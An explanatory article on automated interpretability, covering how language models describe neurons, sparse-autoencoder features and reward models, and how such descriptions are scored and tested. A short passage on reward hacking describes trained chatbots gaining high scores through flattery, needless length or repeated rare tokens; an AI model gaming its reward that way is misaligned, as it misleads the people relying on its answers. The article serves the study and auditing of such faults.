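# Automated interpretability and the auditing of reward models

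## What is being explained: units, reward models and descriptions

Automated interpretability uses language models to write plain-language descriptions of what another model, or a part of it, responds to. A description is usually a short phrase, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". The model under study is called the target model, and the model that writes the description is called the explainer. Automation matters because networks have too many parts for people to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, a small language model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025).

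The same methods apply to reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. The chatbot learns to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, so faults in the reward model spread to the chatbot. Auditors therefore try to describe what a given reward model rewards, preferably before a chatbot learns its faults.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. A neuron, as Feldhus and Kopf define it, is one of the intermediate numbers in the feed-forward part, computed by applying a simple non-linear function to a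 weighted sum of the incoming activations. The neuron fires on a token when that number is positive.

Most neurons don't stand for just one thing. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of content. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The network can use more directions than the space has dimensions, as long as few concepts are present at once. For example, two neurons could carry three concepts as arrows at 120 degrees to one another. The first neuron's value would then change with all three concepts, so any single phrase describing that neuron would be partly wrong.

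A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) give a plain account of how it works in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder takes the activations $x$ for one token and computes a value $f_i(x)$ for each of a very large number of features. A decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one fixed direction $d_i$ per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value:

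$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations. The second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Together they push the autoencoder to reconstruct each token's activations from only a few active features.

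The largest autoencoder in that study had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The splitting is far from complete. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and about 65% of the features never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

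The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, not meaning, and researchers hope that features people can understand will emerge as a by-product. Often they do. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two regular failures. An autoencoder may split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature may absorb part of a broader one, so that the broad feature does not fire on text where it should. A feature's failure to fire is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the information. Autoencoders also lose some of what the network computes. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.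 So even a perfect set of feature descriptions would cover only part of the target model's computation.

A neuron and a feature each give one number for a token in its context, and both count as units for description.

### How a reward model learns, and what its scores do

Some goals, such as giving a helpful answer, are hard to write down as a rule, but people can usually say which of two answers they like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model to learn from these choices and turn them into a training signal.

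*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using what became the standard method for chatbots. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked model-written ones. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs of responses to compare. The researchers then removed a language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, and trained the model to output a single number for a prompt and response together.

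The link between that number and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats the probability that people prefer response A to response B as a function of the gap between their scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

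$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a prompt asks how to boil an egg, and the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the contractor chose A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the contractor chose B. When the contractor chose B, training raises B's score and lowers A's, and the gradient on the scores is nearly three times as large as when the contractor chose A and training widens the gap.

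Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same losses, because only the difference between the scores matters, as Lambert (2025) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so any amount that depends on the prompt alone also cancels out. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer about eggs that scores higher than an answer about tax law is not necessarily better.

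The human choices are noisy as well, and reward models predict them imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors who had supplied training data, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors.

Its scores then train the policy, the language model that will become the chatbot. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more likely. In the usual form, training maximises the average of

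$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ gives the policy's probability of writing response $y$ and $\pi_0$ the probability under the model it started from. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Human feedback is now only one part of chatbot training. For mathematics and code, developers also use programs that check answers directly. Reward models remain important for matters such as style and tone, where, as Lambert notes, people's preferences are hard to quantify.

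Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores with responses that people do not want. It can happen because training optimizes the policy for the score, which is only a proxy for human judgment. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, list some known results: flattery, needless length, and answers that are more convincing without being more accurate. Lambert adds policies that repeat rare tokens because an accident of reward model training gave those tokens a high score. The drift penalty slows reward hacking but does not fix the fault in the reward model.

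### One procedure for all three

A neuron, a feature and a reward model are engineered very differently, but seen from outside, each is a function that takes in text and returns a number. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) calls any such function a text module. It applies one method both to parts of BERT, an older language model, and to statistical models that predict how small regions of a human brain respond to language.

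The explainer first looks at texts that drew high outputs from the target and proposes a description of what they share. Researchers then use the description to predict the target's outputs on new texts and compare the predictions with the real outputs. A description's fidelity is how well it predicts the target's outputs on new inputs. In the version by Singh and colleagues, a language model writes some sentences that fit the description and some that do not, and the description is good if the fitting sentences draw clearly higher outputs. The procedure does not require access to the target's inner workings.

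The description of a unit might be "names of parks", and the description of a reward model might be "responses with numbered lists". A neuron gives a number for every token, so researchers have to average or otherwise combine these to get one number for a text. In the standard reward model design, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets it out, only the output at the last token is used. An explainer that studies a neuron can therefore identify which word activated it. With a reward model, it gets only a whole response and one score, and has to work out which of the response's hundreds of properties were responsible for the score.

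Singh and colleagues name two limits of their method that also apply to reward models. It assumes that a short phrase can capture the target's behaviour, and it describes only the texts with the highest outputs. The second limit can mislead with reward models, because a list of the highest-scoring texts across many prompts may largely reflect which prompts have high scores, and a prompt's overall score level has no meaning under the Bradley-Terry loss. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this problem.

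The prompt also matters because a reward model may favour a property in answers to some requests and not others. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting habits on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model with public weights. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, the model favoured only bold text. On 64 prompts that asked for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Of these two sets, "prefers lists" is true only for the how-to prompts, so a description that leaves out the prompts is incomplete.

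Reward models also differ from neurons and features in having a specified purpose. Nobody specified what a given neuron should respond to, so if it fires on semicolons, only a description of it can be wrong. Much the same is true of features with alarming names. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into their mere existence, because a model may represent the concept of lying without telling lies. A reward model, by contrast, is meant to stand in for human judgment. If it gives extra points for semicolons, the description "rewards semicolons" may be correct and the reward model at fault.

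### Prediction, cause and desirability

Suppose an explainer reports that a reward model prefers longer responses. That report raises three separate questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

One test of a description is whether it predicts how its target behaves on new inputs. If a description says that a reward model favors longer responses, researchers can check whether longer responses score higher on prompts that the explainer never saw. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for feature descriptions this way. They rate the evidence as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and as moderate if the description correctly predicts which unseen examples activate the feature and which do not. For stronger support, they want tests on near misses to show that the description picks out this feature and not a similar one.

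*Does the described property cause the output?* Longer responses may score higher because the reward model responds to thoroughness and thorough answers tend to be long. Padding a response with empty sentences would then gain nothing, even though length predicts the score quite well. Sharkey and colleagues similarly object that descriptions of units drawn from top-activating examples report a correlation. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the property and see whether the output changes too. An active unit also affects the rest of the network, and a correct description of when the unit fires may give little information about those effects.

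*Is the response to the property desirable?* People, or a language model acting as judge in their place, must decide whether extra length makes an answer better, because measurements of the target cannot show this. They may well decide that it does for a how-to guide but not for a request for a single date.

The answers can differ in a way that matters for auditing. A reward model might give a large bonus to an odd phrase that appears in one of every ten thousand ordinary responses. A description that omits this quirk would still predict almost every score correctly, so its measured fidelity would be very high. But at that initial rate, a training run that samples a million responses would produce the phrase about a hundred times, and each time the bonus would make the policy more likely to use it again.

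## Describing a unit from the texts that activate it

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL from the texts that activate it, then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. Their work set the pattern for this method, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still presents these two steps as the typical pipeline.

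### Explain, then simulate

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lays out the procedure, which for one neuron runs as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on many 64-token passages of ordinary text and keep the five on which the neuron fires most strongly.
2. Set negative activations to zero, scale the rest to a range of 0 to 10 and round them to whole numbers.
3. Show GPT-4 the five passages, with the number for each token, and have it write a short description.
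4. Give GPT-4 the description and some new passages without their activations. It now acts as a simulator and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages, the score is the Pearson correlation:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

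The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the description is "days of the week" and the test sentence is "We met on Tuesday in Paris". The simulator predicts an activation of 10 for "Tuesday" and 0 for the other five words. The neuron's real activations are 8 on "Tuesday", 4 on "Paris" and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is 0.88, although the description misses the response to "Paris".

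OpenAI considered a neuron well explained if its explanation scored at least 0.8. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, roughly a third of one per cent, reached that score, and that most of these were not very interesting. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, and scores fell in the deeper layers. These results date from 2023, and the explainer is now several generations old.

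A low score has at least two possible causes. The explainer may have written a poor description, or the neuron may have no good short description. Human-written descriptions beat GPT-4's but also scored low, which suggests the second cause. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university course notes, summarises an experiment that also supports it. The OpenAI team started with random directions in the activations of layer 10, then alternated between having GPT-4 describe a direction and adjusting the direction to fit its description better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons of the same layer. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the team optimised them for the same score it reported. But the result shows that GPT-4 could write high-scoring descriptions when the unit allowed one.

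High scores had problems too. Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain no activations to predict. OpenAI therefore scored each description on five passages with top activations and five random ones, a method called top-and-random sampling. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 in the released data and tested the descriptions of 300 of them. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and write a sentence containing each, then checked whether the neuron fired on those sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

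The neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired (recall). One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this top group, higher OpenAI scores did not go with better precision and recall (correlation −0.1).

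The test was strict because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. GPT-4 had written its descriptions from only the strongest activations, so weak activations may account for some of the missing recall. They can't explain why a neuron did not fire on a word that its description covers. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a score based on random passages can miss such errors in a description. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be described as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

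### Detection and fuzzing

By 2024 researchers had sparse autoencoders with millions of features, and simulation was too expensive to run on all of them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. Simulation needed about 24,000 prompt tokens to check five passages, while the group's replacement methods needed fewer than 800.

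The replacements no longer predict exact activation levels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that a description should work as a yes-or-no classifier. A typical feature is active in fewer than one in ten thousand contexts, so most of the variation in its output is between zero and nonzero values. A description that identifies when the feature is active therefore captures most of what there is to predict.

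In *detection*, the scoring model reads the description and a few whole passages, then outputs 1 for each passage where it predicts the feature will activate and 0 for the others. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature for the tight end position in American football. A passage about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1, and a passage about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0. The scoring model does not have to identify which word activates the feature.

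In *fuzzing*, markers surround some tokens in each passage, and the scoring model judges whether those tokens fit that description. Markers around "tight end" are correct. If a passage mentions offensive line coaches but the markers surround "about", the right answer is 0, even though the passage concerns football. Fuzzing is closer to simulation because the scoring model has to connect the description to particular words.

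Comparing the two scores can be useful because a description that names the right word but omits the necessary context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow and has high precision but low recall.

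Detection can expose the broad description only if the test includes passages with "stop" in other contexts. EleutherAI scored each feature on 50 passages that activated it, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 20 random passages that did not. Few random passages contain a given word in the wrong context, and the group called them a weak signal for precision. It suggested taking harder negative examples from features whose directions in the network are similar. The group also found that its scoring model failed to recognise passages with wrongly placed markers, even though the group had placed those markers at random. On average, the two scores correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores, which is reassuring only if simulation scores are sound.

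### Scores that miss descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Whether a score catches such errors depends partly on its formula. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. For each candidate description, they compute recall, precision and *intersection over union*, which is

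$$\frac{\text{pictures that fit the description and activate the neuron}}{\text{pictures that fit the description, activate the neuron, or both}}$$

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it fits every picture that activates the neuron, even though it also fits the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate it. "Dog" has perfect precision because both dogs activate the neuron, even though the cat does too. Intersection over union is the only one of the three metrics on which "pet" alone scores highest. The common practice of showing people a neuron's top-activating examples and asking whether the description fits them measures only recall, so it would accept "animal".

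Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks. Both start from the correct labels, which record whether the right description applies to each input.

- The *Missing Labels Test* removes each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- The *Extra Labels Test* adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

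A sound measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. To pass, a measure had to drop by more than 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale for over 90% of units in each test. The researchers ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. Of 18 measures, five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, but it also shifts with a neuron's average activation, which is unrelated to the description.

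Most failures occur because activations are rare. If a feature fires on 100 texts out of 100,000, and a description fits those 100 and another 100 at random, the description has an intersection over union of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67. Balanced accuracy, a popular alternative, averages the shares of activating and non-activating texts that are classified correctly. The description classifies all 100 activating texts and 99,800 of the 99,900 others correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, which is almost perfect even though it fits twice as many texts as it should.

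This matters for detection and fuzzing because EleutherAI reported both as balanced accuracy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) mainly argues that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in such scores. It uses the area under the ROC curve instead, which is the probability that a random activating text ranks above a random non-activating one, but this measure also fails the Extra Labels Test. Changing the formula would help only so far. In the example above, a sample of 20 random non-activating texts has about a 2% chance of including any of the 100 that the description wrongly covers, and without one of those texts, the mistake can't affect the score, whatever the formula.

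OpenAI's original score shows the same dependence on sampling. Pearson correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of real units when inputs were sampled uniformly, but for 60% with top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as the reason Huang and colleagues found so many errors in descriptions with scores above 0.8.

Scores based on newly written texts, like that of Singh and colleagues, err in the opposite direction. If the pets neuron is described as "dogs", all the new sentences will be about dogs and the neuron will fire on every one, so the test will miss that it also fires on cats. The score of Singh and colleagues is essentially a difference between average outputs, a measure that failed the Missing Labels Test.

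### Choosing examples, and a stricter language

Researchers can try to get better descriptions by changing which passages the explainer reads, whereas better scoring only helps them reject bad ones. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each. When all 40 came from the top of the activation range, the descriptions were concise and specific but failed to cover weaker activations. Passages spread evenly over the whole range sometimes led to descriptions too vague to be useful. The researchers recommend a random sample of activating passages, although the resulting descriptions are somewhat less accurate for the strongest activations.

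The wording is a separate difficulty. Before they could test the description "years between 2000 and 2003", Huang and colleagues had to decide whether it includes 2003. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free English with a small formal language. It borrows its form from regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, and they built it after looking through thousands of features by hand. Its main parts are:

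| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | words for colours, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:symbol color:])` | the string only in text about politics |

The parts of a formal description can follow one another, be alternatives or be optional. A feature that fires on a politician's surname after a title is written as `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`. One English description took 17 words to describe the sequence 54 as a year, time or other number, and its formal equivalent is `[:symbol 54:]`.

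Boggust and colleagues compared the formal descriptions with two standard kinds of English description, on 100 features per layer from autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all of them. The formal descriptions scored about as well, and their median length was 41 characters, against 139 and 55 for the English versions. The formal descriptions of similar features were also more alike, which makes duplicates easier to find. Detection was again measured by balanced accuracy, so similar scores do not show that the formal descriptions are equally precise. Although each symbol has an exact meaning, some vagueness remains because a language model or a person still has to decide what belongs in the field "political title".

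### Agents that test their own descriptions

An explainer that reads a fixed set of passages cannot test how the unit would respond if one of them were different. In 2023, OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 propose counterexamples and then revise its description based on the neuron's actual response. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) extends this into a cycle of experiments. Its agent keeps several rival descriptions of a feature. For each one, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not, runs them through the target model, and scores the description on seven measures. It then writes a revised description based on the weakest results.

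For one feature, the ordinary method produced the description "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent's experiments indicated that the texts also had to be in informal French. For another feature, two descriptions, one about code and equations and one about medical research, kept scoring about equally well, so the agent reported both and marked the feature as polysemantic.

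Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the gain from revision by ranking each one-shot description against the descriptions from up to four rounds of revision. A revised description came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's language model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They interpret this as consistent improvement, but if an original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini and Claude results are therefore close to chance, and the Claude figure comes from only 60 features. With GPT-4o-mini, the original won 37% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance. A fair test would compare the original with a single final revision, on texts that the agent had not used. The win rates are weak evidence that experiments usually improve a description, although the French example is a good illustration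 of what they can add.

### The case that most neurons are legible

All these methods assume, based on the low scores of 2023, that most neurons are too tangled to describe and that features are the better unit. Cammarata, a member of the original OpenAI team, challenged this assumption in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have one main function and that earlier tools and models made them seem more tangled than they are.

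The essay reports that the 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, a 2025 language model, a neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a pole. From preliminary audits of this model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and different measures, so the gap between them does not measure progress. Cammarata adds that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored and on what is accepted as a single job.

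When seemingly unrelated inputs activate the same neuron, Cammarata thinks that most of these combinations grew step by step from a common origin, whereas superposition would make them arbitrary. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". To someone who sees only the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated. He also retrained InceptionV1, an image model in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He used newer architectural components but kept the size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

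In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents run experiments on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, for the reasons that Oikarinen and colleagues set out, and a description that was much too broad could score as well. Stronger evidence comes from switching a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that the method could in principle repair. That figure applies to strong activations, which the paper finds have most of the effect on the rest of the network.

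The paper also reports that the model needs few of its neurons at any one moment. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert layers, the blocks that the model switches between from token to token, raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had earlier found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them per token, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. This number affects how many neurons an explanation of one prediction would have to cover. It does not contradict the claim that each neuron has one main function, and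 inneratom-ai has announced a separate test of that claim.

If Cammarata is right, the tools of 2023 were part of the problem. Like those tools, most current methods describe what makes a neuron fire but not what it does next. OpenAI acknowledged this limit at the time, noting that a neuron that fires on full stops might be preparing the model to capitalise the next word. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about password-cracking software and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. The automated description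 of when that neuron fires does not mention "John".

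## Tests against known functions and by intervention

Researchers test explainers on functions they have built themselves, whose correct descriptions they know in advance. Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so nobody could be sure that an explainer had described it wrongly. Suppose a hidden function takes the name of a country and returns its capital, except that it returns "undefined" for countries in South America. An explainer that tries only Japan, France and Kenya will write "returns the capital of a country", which fits all three results but is wrong for a dozen countries.

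### Modules built from a phrase

Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial text modules for this purpose. Each contains a hidden phrase, such as "related to math", and an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The module returns the negative distance between its input's list and the hidden phrase's list, so inputs closer in meaning to the phrase get higher outputs.

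The explainer had no information about the hidden phrase. It ran every three-word sequence from a collection of texts through the module, and GPT-3 wrote five candidate descriptions from 30 of the 50 sequences with the highest outputs. The method's usual scoring step then chose one description by comparing the module's outputs for sentences that fit each description with its outputs for sentences that did not. The researchers checked by hand whether the chosen description meant the same as the hidden phrase.

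| Condition | Correct with the scoring step | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Texts chosen to suit the module | 88% | 75% |
| Texts from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Heavy noise added to the outputs | 68% | 46% |

The second row is closer to a real audit, where nobody knows beforehand which texts will matter. The scoring step helped in all three conditions, and descriptions with higher scores were more often correct, which is some evidence that the score works. Some of the failures were near misses, but for the hidden phrase "ungrammatical" the explainer produced "language". Three words are probably too few to show that a sentence is ungrammatical.

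### The FIND benchmark

A larger and more varied test came from Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*. Their benchmark has 2,275 functions of four kinds:

| Kind | Number | Simple example | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | $x \mapsto ax+b$ | noise, or random values on one interval |
| String | 1,000 | "apple" becomes "elppa" | two operations in a row |
| Entity | 200 | high output for words about chess | high output for either of two concepts |
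| Relation | 75 | country to capital | "undefined" for one group of inputs |

Each function is a short program, and its code is the known answer. For the string, entity and relation functions, GPT-4 also turned the code into a plain-language reference description. The entity and relation functions call Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight language model, which has instructions to apply the rule. For an entity function, Vicuna must answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if not. The output is the probability of a 1, as a share of the probability of either answer:

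$$s=\frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

Schwettmann and colleagues gave a language model a command for running a function on any inputs it chose. This agent could test inputs, look at the outputs, form a hypothesis and test again, with no limit on the number of rounds. It could not see the function's code.

In one run, GPT-4 investigated an entity function for road transport. It began with six everyday words, and only "car" got a high output (0.98). In the next batch, "bicycle" got 0.41 and "airplane" almost nothing. GPT-4 then tried other vehicles: "bus" got 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" close to zero. In the last batch, "motorcycle" got 0.95 and "helicopter" almost nothing, and GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. That is nearly right, though the low output for "train" suggests that "ground" is too broad. GPT-4 was also lucky that its first six words included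 "car". The agents tended to start with simple words, which don't help identify a function for arachnids or for *The New York Times*.

The benchmark scores answers in two ways. For numeric and string functions, the agent also writes code that should reproduce the function. String code must match the true outputs exactly on test strings. Numeric code passes if its normalised squared error is below 0.1 for inputs from −128 to 128, where $f$ is the true function and $g$ the agent's version:

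$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^2\big]}<0.1$$

A second language model tests the descriptions written in words. It reads a description and three input-output pairs, only one of which comes from the function, and picks the pair that fits. Each function gets ten such questions, and random guessing scores 0.33. Schwettmann and colleagues trained a version of Vicuna for this task, and its scores agreed closely with those of human raters.

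GPT-4, the best agent, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code succeeded for 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions. Its verbal descriptions of the string functions scored 0.82, but the test for those is much easier. If a function reverses a word and then changes a letter, the description "reverses the word" is usually enough to tell the right input-output pair from two unrelated ones.

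On entity functions, the agent scored 0.56 when it had to find its own inputs. The score rose to 0.89 when it started from ten words chosen by people, two of which were related to the concept. GPT-4 also scored 0.89 when it read those ten words and their outputs without running any experiments. The agent's main difficulty with these functions was therefore finding a relevant word, since two were enough to suggest the concept.

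The most worrying result was that when a relation function had an exception, like the one for South America, the agent almost always missed it. Schwettmann and colleagues think the agent tried too few inputs. The mistake hardly affected the score, because only two of the ten questions concerned the exception. Functions with exceptions even scored slightly higher than those without.

One numeric function shows the same weakness in the other score:

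$$f(x)=5.2-4.5\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi}{5.9}(x-5.7)\Big)$$

The function's value is about 9.7 for low inputs and 0.7 for high ones, with the drop between roughly 4 and 8. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, so it had the correct values, but it wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0, "with some noise". The formula contains no noise. At $x=3$, GPT-4's code returns 0.7, while the true value is 9.7. The wrong answer still passes because the two functions differ on only about 5% of the test range and the normalised error is about 0.04.

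### Known answers in trained networks

Some units in trained networks also have a known answer. The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron per class, so the correct description of the "goldfish" neuron is "goldfish". Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons to test the scores. They scored every neuron against every candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation did best, at 0.88. The same correlation with top-and-random sampling, OpenAI's method from 2023, reached only 0.66, and recall reached 0.67. These neurons are easier than most because training tied each one to a label.

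Sharkey and colleagues point to two ways to know in advance what components deeper inside a network do. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, or train a network under constraints that make it follow a chosen structure.

Published research is another source of known functions. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues collected six studies in which people had worked out what particular attention heads do. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 ran its own experiments on the same heads, and its descriptions matched the published ones fairly well. The researchers found two reasons to distrust that result.

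The published answers were sometimes doubtful. One head was labelled a "previous-token head", but in a check on 150 passages, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Claude had also memorised at least one of the studies, and could list the heads by number, with their functions, without running any experiments. Memory did not fully explain the agent's accuracy, which fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of its experimental results with shuffled ones. Still, an explainer may have read the answer to any well-known case, which is a good reason to prefer newly built functions.

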